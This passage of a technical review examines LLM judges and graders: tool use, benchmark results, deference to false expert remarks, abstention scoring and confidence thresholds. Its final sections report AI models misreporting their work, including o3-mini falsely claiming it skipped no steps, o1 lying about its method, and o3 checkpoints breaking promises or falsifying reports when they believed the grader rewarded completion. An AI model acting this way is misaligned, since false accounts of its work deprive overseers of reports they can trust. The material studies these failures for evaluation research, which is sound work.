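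### Training a judge to use code

All these judges used tools because a prompt told them to. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to do it. Their TIR-Judge writes a short Python program, reads the output, and either writes another program or gives its verdict. The researchers started from small open models, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and about 26,000 examples in which one answer was known to be better than another. The judge practised on these and received a reward for each attempt:

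reward = R × (0.1 + 0.9k)

R is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of k is 1 if the code ran without errors, the judge made no more than three calls, and the output had the required format; otherwise k is 0. A right verdict therefore earns 1 with working code and 0.1 with broken code. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, any use of code sets k to 0, which teaches the judge not to use the tool when it doesn't help.

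The table gives average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following questions. The trained judge is the version whose training used no examples from a stronger model.

| Base model | Task | Text only | Code tool, no training | Code tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Compare two answers | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Compare two answers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
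| Qwen3-4B | Score each answer alone | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Score each answer alone | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Compare two answers | 74.8% | 78.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score each answer alone | 61.9% | 67.1% | – |

Giving the small models a code interpreter barely helped them compare answers. It made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at scoring answers one at a time, which is closer to how rubric judges work. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited from the tool without special training, so current large models may not need the training that small ones do.

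Training also improves a judge in other ways, so the rise in the last column is not all due to code execution. To isolate its effect, Xu and colleagues trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code execution was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly less accurate on chat and safety.

In one published case, the prompt asks for a letter in capitals that contains at least 40 Os. The untrained Qwen3-8B, counting without running code, found 23 in the first letter and 20 in the second, concluded that both had failed, and chose the second. TIR-Judge counted with a program and found 58 and 60. It also found some lower-case text in the second letter, so it chose the first.

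In this case, the response contains all the evidence the judge needs. The judge was bad at counting and code fixed that, but a capable, patient reader could have counted correctly without it. Much of what TIR-Judge learned to check is also contained in the response, since its Python environment holds neither the user's files nor a record of what the model did. The results support giving judges code for criteria such as "under 300 words" or "the totals add up", but they are weaker evidence about criteria that depend on the outside world.

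### Do the usual benchmarks need tools?

You et al. compared tool-using judges with text-only ones on three widely used benchmarks. They used published scores where available and ran the missing tests themselves. The table lists three judges with tools, then three that only reason in text.

| Judge | Tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge 8B | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
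| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM 7B | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 7B | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| RRM 7B | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

Only TIR-Judge keeps up with the text-only models, and it is clearly ahead only on RM-Bench. Part of that lead must come from something other than tools, because TIR-Judge scored 80.1 on the benchmark's chat questions, where its training had discouraged it from using code, against 69.3 for the best text-only judge in the table. On JudgeBench's mathematics questions, where code ought to help, RRM beat it by 83.2 to 71.8. The judges also differ in base model and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of tools, whether positive or negative.

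These benchmarks contain few criteria that a judge could check only with tools. Each item is a pair of finished answers with a label for the better one. The chat and safety items, which make up a large part of RewardBench and RM-Bench, depend mostly on the content of the answers. Running code could help with the programming items, and search could help with the knowledge items in JudgeBench. But no item comes with a database to query or a folder to open, so questions such as whether a refund went through cannot arise. You et al. also say that the three benchmarks do not isolate tool use or the gathering of evidence. The uneven results are a good reason not to add tools to every judge, but they provide little evidence about criteria (b) to (d).

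### Access to the system the agent changed

Such questions do arise in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 155 tasks and 516 agent runs covering web research, file management, Postgres databases, and office work in PowerPoint, Word and Excel. For all tasks except web research, the researchers replay the agent's actions in a fresh environment so that the judge sees the system as the agent left it. The judge can then list a folder, open a file, query a table or examine the screen. For comparison, the same model also judges the run from the transcript alone.

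The labels for files, databases and office work come from scripts that inspect the final state, and people reviewed them. Human annotators labelled most of the research answers item by item. For a smaller share, the label is the majority vote of six language models.

Averaged over the seven kinds of task, access to tools raised F1 for successful runs from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. As with Dücker and colleagues' scores, these should be compared with a baseline. Based on the published error rates, a judge that always answered "success" would score about 67. Both models scored below that when they read only the transcript, and about 5 and 10 points above it with tools.

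Shi and colleagues write that their tool-using judges consistently beat the leading judges without tools. That holds for DeepSeek, but GPT-5 mini with tools scored below the 75.1 that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached without them. A much stronger judge can evidently make up for some missing access, perhaps because a transcript often shows the agent inspecting the result itself.

F1 for successes also hides what happened to the failures. The next table gives DeepSeek's two kinds of error.

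| Task | Failures accepted, transcript only | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, transcript only | Successes rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Deep web research | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| PowerPoint | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Word | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
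| Excel | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

In most rows, the tools helped mainly by stopping the judge from rejecting good work, and did much less to expose bad work. With full access to the files, DeepSeek still accepted about half of the failed runs, and on databases it accepted more than half. GPT-5 mini did somewhat better with tools, accepting 38% of the failed file tasks and 35% of the failed database tasks. These acceptance rates are more relevant than the F1 scores when the judge's purpose is to catch false successes. The office rows include few runs (only 24 for Word), so a single changed verdict moves a rate by about 8 points.

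The researchers sorted DeepSeek's errors by cause. On file tasks, about 56% of its errors came from misreading what a tool returned, about 37% from reasoning badly from correct evidence, and only about 7% from skipping a necessary check or using the wrong tool. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge compared every file, found that one copy of each duplicate was still in the old folder, and noted that under a strict reading the task had failed. It then passed the run because it considered the agent's looser reading defensible. In another case, the agent had tried to fix a bug by changing an unrelated line. The judge read the whole program but focused on the changed line and never examined the one with the bug.

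DeepSeek's scores rose when it was allowed more rounds of interaction for checking, especially when the starting limit was low. More reasoning between checks had no consistent effect, and GPT-5 mini did better at a medium reasoning setting than at a high one. Access didn't always help. In a smaller comparison of four other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with access on web research and PowerPoint tasks but fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

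### Judges that find the evidence and then defer

A judge may also collect the right evidence, understand it, and still rule against it. *Grounded but Not Immune* tests whether a false claim about an expert's verdict can cause this. The judge receives the transcript and tools for inspecting the finished work. It first rules on each run three times, and the majority counts as its verdict. It then rules three more times with one sentence added to its instructions, which falsely states that a domain expert has already reviewed the run and determined the opposite. The researchers count how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong. They use four judges and about 980 runs from five datasets, including the file, database and research tasks in AJ-Bench.

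In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the new rows, checked several of their fields, and passed the run with 0.99 confidence. When given a remark that the agent had failed, it made the same checks and wrote that the database evidence strongly indicated success, but it marked the run as failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

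| Judge | Accuracy without the remark | Correct verdicts overturned, all datasets | Correct verdicts overturned, databases | Accuracy with misleading remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 48% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 26% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 77% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 48% | 50.5% |

The last column is a worst case because it assumes that a remark appears only where it points away from the truth. On individual datasets, the rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% (36 of 47 verdicts) for Qwen on databases. Sonnet's low overall rate may make it look better than it is, because Sonnet produced the runs in two of the five datasets, including the software repairs.

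Adding the remark turned the most accurate judge into the least accurate. In about three quarters of Opus's overturned verdicts and two thirds of Sonnet's, the judge investigated much as it had without the remark, reached the correct conclusion, and then reversed it. Telling these judges to investigate more may not help. Both Claude models gave in to the remark slightly more often on runs where they had made more checks, though those runs may have been harder.

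The two open-weight judges more often invented a reason or stopped early. A judge can also stop early when the remark is favourable. In one task, an agent was supposed to analyse a company's 240,124 current salaries but instead made up a table of 12 employees. Without a remark, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, noticed the difference, and gave the work 25% for completeness. When told that an expert had approved the work, it made 11 tool calls, down from 30, never queried the real tables, and gave 95%.

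A judge cannot know that the remark is false, and an expert's opinion is normally some evidence, so a small loss of confidence would be reasonable. It is much harder to defend a judge that counts all 200 rows and then fails the migration. A note with almost no authority, in which the writer said only that they had skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished, still overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across judges and datasets.

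Rubric judges may well encounter such remarks in practice, as a note from an earlier reviewer, a label from a cheaper first screening, or a rubric written with a particular mistake in mind. The effect depends on the wording. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of several kinds of error a failed run contained. When a note said that the errors were present, Sonnet added 46% to 65% of the kinds it had not marked before, compared with 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for them.

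The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet. The most effective was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable, which cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced how often a remark corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of these corrections came from a useful check that the remark had prompted. In the rest, the judge either deferred to a remark that happened to be right or looked again at evidence it already had. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of remark it had to counter, so it might work less well against other kinds.

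### Remaining errors and cost

Weak search results can mislead even a judge that weighs evidence fairly. In Findeis and colleagues' system, the language model alone decides what the search results prove, and nothing verifies the pages. A search for the rainfall figure might return the average for a nearby airport, or a website that copied a wrong number. Ma and colleagues found that judges accept a wrong value more readily when they see the same value elsewhere, and web pages often repeat one another. Evidence can also be lost from long pages. In AJ-Bench's research tasks, the model summarises each page before judging, and the summary may leave out the one line that matters. Either problem could help explain why DeepSeek accepted more wrong items in deep research once it could search, though the researchers did not test this.

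A judge's own tests can pass a broken script or fail a working one. If the rainfall file marks missing readings as −999, a judge that tests the script on three ordinary readings will pass it, even though on the real file the script averages in the −999s and reports far too little rain. Another judge might expect a column called "rain" when the file has "precip_mm", and fail a script that works. Running the script on the user's actual file avoids the second mistake, but it exposes the first only if the judge checks whether the result is plausible. Test code can also fail to run. In Xu and colleagues' study, the untrained Qwen3-8B made syntax errors in about 5% of its code, and training reduced that to 1.2%.

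A judge that checks the right thing can still reach the wrong verdict if the state has changed since the run. For example, a customer may cancel a booking an hour after the agent made it, and a judge that queries the airline's database the next day will not find it. AJ-Bench avoids this problem by replaying each run to its final state. It also excludes tasks that depend on fast-changing prices or ratings, and office tasks whose screens were unstable, so its scores do not include this kind of error. Developers can preserve the final state by saving a copy of the files and database when the agent stops. The copy also helps if the judge reruns a script and overwrites the output file it was supposed to inspect.

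Tools also multiply the amount of work. Grading one model's answers on HealthBench one criterion at a time already takes almost 50,000 calls. If a tool-using judge needed ten steps for each criterion, it would take nearly half a million, and the later calls would be longer because the judge rereads what it has already found. Findeis and colleagues used most of their computing on the tool steps and reused the same tool runs for every baseline to save money. Shi and colleagues ran their full comparison on only two models because of their budget.

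Xu and colleagues report no extra running time for TIR-Judge, whose training favoured short reasoning and few calls. But its checks are brief Python programs, and a judge that has to click through a spreadsheet or read several websites cannot be as quick. Developers can reduce calls by having the judge search only when it is unsure, or by giving it tools only for the criteria that need them. A fixed limit on checks is riskier, because DeepSeek's scores on AJ-Bench fell when it had fewer rounds for checking.

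## Experiments that let the judge say it cannot assess a criterion

Many judges have no tools, and those that do may still not find the evidence they need. Anthropic's guide to testing agents advises developers to give the judge "a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it does not have enough information, so that it does not make something up. The guide does not discuss how an "Unknown" should count towards the total score, though that choice can decide which of two responses scores higher.

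Autorubric, the program by Rao and Callison-Burch, lets its judge answer CANNOT_ASSESS instead of MET or UNMET, and the developer chooses how to score that answer. But the default prompt discourages it. The prompt defines CANNOT_ASSESS as insufficient evidence, adds "use rarely", and reserves it for cases such as missing attachments or garbled text. The judge should not use it when it can make a reasonable inference, and it must cite text from the response as evidence for its verdict. In the rainfall example, a judge that followed these instructions carefully could infer from "I ran it" that the model ran the script, and cite that same claim as evidence.

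### What an unassessed criterion does to the score

Autorubric's full scoring formula extends the simple one for rubrics without penalties. S is the sum of each criterion's weight times its value v, taken over the criteria that still count after the program has dealt with abstentions. W₊ is the sum of their positive weights, and W₋ is the total size of their negative weights, which are penalties. Then

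score = S / W₊, if any positive weights count

score = 1 + S / W₋, if only penalties count

score = 0, if nothing counts

The program raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe four ways to treat a criterion that the judge cannot assess. SKIP, the default, removes the criterion from the calculation. ZERO keeps its weight and sets v to 0. PARTIAL sets v to a fraction that the developer chooses, which is 0.5 in the paper's sample code. In the same code, they describe FAIL as the conservative option that treats the criterion as a failure, but they do not explain how it differs from ZERO. The two presumably give the same score for a criterion with a positive weight. They may differ for a penalty, where v = 0 deducts nothing, while a failure could mean the full deduction.

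Suppose the five criteria in the rainfall example have equal weights, and the judge sees only the response and the system prompt. The first response says "I ran it". The judge marks the clear explanation (a) and the units (e) as met, but it cannot assess the published figure (b), whether the script runs (c), or whether the model ran it (d). The second response is equally good but admits that the model did not run the script. The judge can now assess (d), because the admission is good evidence that the criterion is not met.

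| Treatment | Response that claims a run | Response that admits there was no run |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP | 2 / 2 = 1.0 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| ZERO | 2 / 5 = 0.4 | 2 / 5 = 0.4 |
| PARTIAL, at one half | 3.5 / 5 = 0.7 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |

If FAIL also sets v to 0 here, its scores are the same as ZERO's.

SKIP and PARTIAL both favour the unsupported claim, whether or not it is true. Under SKIP, skipping a criterion has the same effect as giving it the response's average on the others. The first response averages 1.0 on the two criteria the judge assessed, so the other three in effect count as met, and it gets full marks, as it would from a judge that believed every word. The second model could also get full marks by deleting its admission, provided the judge then found (d) impossible to assess.

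ZERO removes this advantage, but a model that had run the script would also score 0.4, so doing the extra work would not raise its score. The judge can tell the true claim from the false one only with more evidence. If a transcript showed that neither model had run the script, (d) would be unmet for both, and the two responses would get equal scores under every treatment. A developer who uses SKIP without such evidence can at least report the share of the rubric's weight that the judge assessed, which is 40% for the first response and 60% for the second.

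### Whether judges abstain on the right items

Rao and Callison-Burch tested abstention on one criterion of CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that a language model wrote and labelled. The criterion measures how specific the chatbot's advice is, and it has a "not applicable" option for questions that do not call for advice, such as a request for a definition. This option appears 9 times in the reference labels. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose it in 6 of those 9 cases and in 10 others.

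In those 10 conversations, SKIP removed a criterion that should have counted and carries 14% of the rubric's weight. The numbers are small, but doubtful labels are probably not the main cause. A second round of annotation covered half the conversations and matched the reference on every use of "not applicable".

"Not applicable" and "cannot assess" also mean different things. A criterion about advice does not apply to a response that only gives a definition, and no further evidence would change that, so leaving the criterion out is reasonable. A criterion about whether the model ran the rainfall script does apply, but the judge lacks the record needed to check it. A program that gives both cases the same verdict will also score them the same way.

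In a later comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two decision models, which return only probabilities, against language-model judges. It used 5,003 response-criterion pairs from benchmarks with human ratings. For criteria with graded levels, most judges could choose "Cannot assess / not applicable", a single option that covered both meanings.

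Jev, one of the decision models, abstained on 17 of 25 conversations when judging a criterion about recovering from errors. People also found the criterion hard to apply. Five crowdworkers normally rated each conversation, but some answered "not applicable" for this criterion, which left between one and five usable ratings per conversation. That makes sense if the chatbot made no errors to recover from.

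The accuracy figures cannot show whether Jev abstained on the right conversations. The researchers dropped the "not applicable" ratings before averaging the rest, so a conversation that most raters found impossible to rate could still have a numerical label. They also left the judges' abstentions out of the accuracy calculation. This is fair for measuring the verdicts a judge does give, but a judge can raise its accuracy by abstaining on difficult items. They did not run the same version of Jev without the option to abstain, so the study does not show how offering that option changes the other verdicts.

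A technical fault can also turn a missing verdict into a negative one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned nothing for three of the yes-or-no criteria, and the program recorded all three as unmet. Three cases among thousands hardly matter, but a developer who looked only at the totals would have taken them for real failures.

### Low confidence and missing evidence

A developer can measure a judge's confidence and discard verdicts below a threshold instead of relying on the judge to abstain. This works well if the judge is less confident when it lacks evidence, but a judge with the right document may still be unsure because the document is long or the criterion is vague. In those cases, the developer discards a verdict that a second reading might have settled.

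A judge can also be confident without evidence about the specific case. Suppose 100 responses say "I ran it" and 90 of them are telling the truth. A judge that has learned this rate can give every claim a 90% chance of being true. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the judge is right. But the judge cannot pick out the 10 false claims, and a rule that accepts verdicts with at least 85% confidence would pass all 100. The developer knows whether the judge received a transcript, so they can identify this problem without using the judge's confidence.

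Confidence can still help find ordinary mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the seven sets of graded ratings. On the seventh, a set of student essays, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

The researchers then used the recorded verdicts to simulate a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the other cases to a language-model judge. With the confidence threshold set on separate data, this system beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 percentage points and did worse on six of nine sets. It mainly saved money, because Jev is much cheaper to run.

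The gain was small partly because the judges made the same mistakes. The researchers checked how three language-model judges ruled on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded sets. Of those 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" are debatable, since human raters had disagreed on most of the items that had several raters. The second judge also read the same text as the first, so it would have no new information for assessing a criterion that depends on outside evidence.

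### Searching before abstaining

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add new evidence at the second stage. Their judge decides whether a short answer to a factual question is correct, without a reference answer. It first rules from memory, and the program reads off the probability p that the judge assigns to "True" rather than "False". The judge's uncertainty is

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

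The uncertainty is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If it is at or below a threshold t₁, the program accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the program searches the web for the question, adds the titles and short extracts of the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge rule again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold t₂. If not, it abstains and marks the item for human review, though the researchers did not carry out that review.

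The program sets the thresholds using answers already labelled right or wrong. It runs both stages on all of them and tries many pairs of thresholds. For each pair, it counts the accepted verdicts and how many of them are wrong. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact way to bound a proportion from a sample. If a pair accepts 500 verdicts and 80 are wrong, the observed error rate is 16% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 19%, which meets a target of 20%. Among the pairs that meet the target, the program picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

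Strict error limits require a lot of data. Supporting a limit of 5% takes 59 accepted verdicts, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### What the guarantee covers

If the two thresholds are fixed in advance, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than the calculated limit. It does not guarantee that any particular verdict is right or that the judge had evidence for it. In the example of the 100 claims, the judge could pass all of them, including the 10 false ones, and still meet a target of 15%.

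The guarantee also depends on new items coming from the same source as the labelled ones. A developer who changes the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers has to set the thresholds again. In the main experiments, a small language model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with reference answers, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model's labels.

The program chooses its thresholds by trying many pairs and picking the best, and Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs will look safe by luck. A strict version corrects for this by requiring much stronger evidence for every pair. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted at a target error rate of 20% when Qwen3-8B both writes and judges the answers.

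| Questions | No search | With search | With search, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The strict version has a sound mathematical guarantee for the thresholds it selects, but it abstains on 95% of the answers on Natural Questions. Its correction is more cautious than necessary because it treats every pair of thresholds as a separate risk, even though neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. The main results come from the uncorrected version. Across 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, its error rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed at or below the target. This is good practical evidence, but the average does not show how often individual splits exceeded the target.

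### How much the search contributed

The search results seem to explain only part of the higher coverage. When Badshah and colleagues ran the second-stage prompt without any search results in it, the system accepted 57% of verdicts on HotpotQA at the 20% target, compared with 5% for the first stage alone and 74% with real results. Most of the improvement therefore came without any new evidence. The 57% figure comes from the paper's table and conflicts with its text, which gives a maximum of 7% for the versions without search.

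The first prompt includes a worked example in which the answer is "True", while the second has no example and tells the judge when to choose "False". These differences could change both the verdicts and the judge's confidence, but the researchers did not test them separately. Merely asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct had almost no effect, with 7% accepted.

Search made the judge more accurate in every combination tested. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B correctly judged 44% of its own answers from memory and 88% with search results. But search also made that judge less certain about 14% to 29% of the answers, depending on the question set, sometimes because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

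Coverage was much lower when the answers came from a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and the same 20% target, the system accepted 47% of verdicts on HotpotQA and 48% on PopQA. At a 5% target, no combination accepted more than 21%. All the judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a current commercial judge would probably need to abstain less often.

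Web pages change, so the researchers repeated the searches about three months later for two of the question sets. Fewer than half of the top results were the same, but the old thresholds still kept the error rates below the target, and coverage changed by at most 6 percentage points. Developers may therefore not need to reset the thresholds every time the search results change.

Some errors that search corrected show why confidence is a risky test for missing evidence. One answer named Steve Carell as the voice of a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge, Qwen3-14B, marked it correct and called it "a well-documented fact". The search results named Johnny Depp, and the judge changed its verdict. The researchers ran both stages on every item, but in actual use the program would search only if the first verdict's uncertainty was above the threshold. If that uncertainty had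 been as low as the judge's wording suggested, the program would have accepted the wrong verdict without searching.

### Confidence from the judge's own checks

Badshah and colleagues' method needs the probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible answers, which some providers do not release. Even when they are available, they can be almost useless. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini gave its chosen answer a probability above 0.999 at least 99.4% of the time when it had to reply in a structured format. A threshold cannot separate good verdicts from bad ones if nearly all of them have the same confidence.

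The researchers, who work at the job site Indeed, estimate confidence from the judge's written reasoning instead. In a single request, the judge lists the claims in a text, compares each one with a source document, and combines the results into a verdict. A program then measures three things:

- the share of the judge's steps that agree with its final verdict
- how one-sided the results for the individual claims are
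- how much of the text that the judge quotes really appears in the source

It also counts words, hedges, negations and quotations. A simple statistical model, fitted to examples with known labels, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the verdict is right.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, this estimate separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general facts and 0.91 on scientific claims. The judge's own answer probabilities scored between 0.37 and 0.52. On Indeed's internal data, the method worked best for criteria that compare a text with a source. For a criterion about exaggerated promises, it scored 0.459, slightly worse than chance.

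Human reviewers can use such estimates to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong. When GPT-5.4 mini judged whether a text gave the details of a job correctly, 83.7% of its verdicts were right. Flagging 22.9% of the verdicts for review caught 87.7% of the errors, and 97.1% of the remaining verdicts were right. The researchers used the threshold that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so a threshold chosen before seeing the results might do less well.

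Low agreement between the steps and the verdict is only an indirect sign of error. In the paper's example, a text makes three claims about a job applicant. The judge finds support for two in the résumé but none for the third, and correctly concludes that the text is not accurate. One false claim is enough for that verdict, so the two supported claims do not count against it, but the method still treats the mixed results as a reason for lower confidence. The paper also scores the agreement as two steps out of three, although only one step agrees with the verdict by the paper's own definition.

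Much of the method's success on Indeed's data came from simpler features. With GPT-4.1 mini, counts of words, hedges, negations and quotations alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.832 for all the features together and 0.715 for the three main measures. But these counts did not transfer well to other tasks. A model fitted to Indeed's data scored only 0.517 on the news summaries, so a developer with a new task would probably need new labelled examples.

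Qi and colleagues also found many errors that were hard to detect from the judge's reasoning. On the general facts, 59% of the judge's wrong verdicts followed steps that mostly or entirely agreed with the verdict. In these cases, the judge had the relevant passage and misread it. A judge without the passage could be just as consistent if, for instance, it remembered a wrong rainfall figure and checked every statement against it. The check on quotations could expose an invented source only if the program had the real one, and then the developer could have given that source to the judge.

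The judge in these experiments can also label a single claim as impossible to check. The sample prompt uses VERIFIED for claims with evidence in the résumé, FABRICATED for claims without supporting evidence, and NOT_FOUND for claims the judge cannot check. The text passes if every claim is verified and fails if any claim is fabricated. The published prompt, which is abbreviated, gives no rule for a text with two verified claims and one the judge cannot check. It does tell the judge to pass a text that makes no claims about the applicant, since nothing in it can be inaccurate. If a developer treated NOT_FOUND claims as if they were absent, the text with one uncheckable claim would pass, just as a text with three verified claims would.

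## Experiments in which the judge's verdicts train or steer a model

When developers use a judge's verdicts to steer or train a model, the judge's mistakes can change what the model writes as well as how it scores. Developers may send the judge's complaints back to the model and have it revise its answer. They may also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

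### When an unsupported claim pays

Suppose a model has not run the rainfall script. It can say that it did, or it can admit that it did not. Let p be the probability that the judge passes the unsupported claim, with 1 point for a pass and none for a fail, and let d be the reward for the admission. On average, training favours the claim whenever

p > d

If a criterion is whether the model ran the script, an honest admission that it did not fails the criterion, so d is 0. A false claim to have run it then raises the model's average score even if the judge rarely accepts such claims. A developer can raise d by giving partial credit for the admission, but a judge that sees only the response still cannot tell true claims from false ones. If d is 0.5 and p is 0.4, even a model that did run the script would score higher on average by denying it.

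Halstead and Westover make a similar argument in an essay on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it a short program that finds prime factors and told it to work through every step by hand for the number 6,340,427, then to report whether it had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but the model almost always answered that it was prime, and it frequently reported that it had skipped no steps. In one case, which they chose because it was so blatant, the summary of the model's reasoning includes both an acknowledgement that it had skipped steps and a plan to say that it had not.

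They attribute this to a grader in one stage of OpenAI's training that scored the final answer without seeing the reasoning. A model that has taken a shortcut and is running out of time can start again, admit the shortcut, or falsely claim to have followed the instructions. The grader cannot tell the false claim from real compliance, so all else being equal, it will rate an answer that makes the false claim highest.

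A grader may punish a wrong answer more heavily when the model has vouched for it, so lying about the method is rewarded mainly when the shortcut gives the same answer as the proper method. The essay has some evidence for this. Without a code comment implying that the number was prime, o3-mini still called it prime but lied much less often about having checked every factor.

Halstead and Westover also compared o1, which had gone through this training stage, with o1-preview, which they understood had not. Over five versions of the prompt, o1-preview lied in 61 of 151 attempts and o1 in 123 of 150, according to their table. The percentages in the essay's text, 6.7% and 27%, do not match these counts. The two models may also differ in other training, so this is weak evidence about the cause. They also suggest that the model may take the absurd request to check about 2,500 possible factors by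 hand as an invitation to pretend.

There are several replies to the incentive argument. One is that a developer can audit some responses against the full record and penalise false claims. If audits cover a share a of responses, always detect a false claim, and give it a reward of −L, its average reward falls to

(1 − a)p − aL

With p = 0.9, d = 0.2 and a penalty of L = 1, the false claim no longer raises the model's expected reward once audits cover about 37% of responses. With L = 5, about 12% is enough, but a mistaken audit then harms an honest model more. Audits also reward doing the work, because true claims pass them.

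The developer can also lower p for false claims by showing the judge the record of what the model did. But more context is not always better. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes checking criteria with programs where possible, and showing the judge only the context each criterion needs, so that the model in training has fewer shortcuts to exploit.

A third reply is that models are also penalised for lies that graders can detect, and may therefore learn to be honest about claims that graders cannot check. That depends on whether they have learned to be honest or to produce what graders reward.

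### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

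The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of attempts after learning that the grader rewards completion, and in 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% mostly reflects its usual behaviour. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour more. This suggests that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, which makes the third reply less reassuring for models trained in this way. But the tests measured broken promises and falsified reports, not plain false claims that a task was done. The documents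 also described situations much like the coding test, and they changed the model's belief about what the grader prefers, not about whether the grader can check.

### Revising an answer on a blind judge's advice

A judge can also steer a model without training it. Kumar and colleagues, whose judges raised many false alarms when they lacked the source, also sent the judges' reports to the models that had written the answers. Each model revised its own work, and the researchers scored the revisions automatically, without another judge. For instruction following, a program checked 1,664 requirements in 1,080 responses.

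In the instruction and arithmetic tests, the blind judge saw only the response, not the instruction or problem. In the question-answering test, it saw the question but not the supporting text. The revising model still had its original task in every test. For comparison, some models were told only to revise, and others received a true report of what was wrong. In the instruction test, that report listed the failed requirements, and in the other two it only marked the answer as incorrect.

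| Feedback | Instructions: requirements met | Questions: correct answers | Arithmetic: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instructions, the blind judge's advice was worse than no advice. Models that received it fixed 90 failed requirements but broke 331 that they had already met. Models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. When the process was repeated on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

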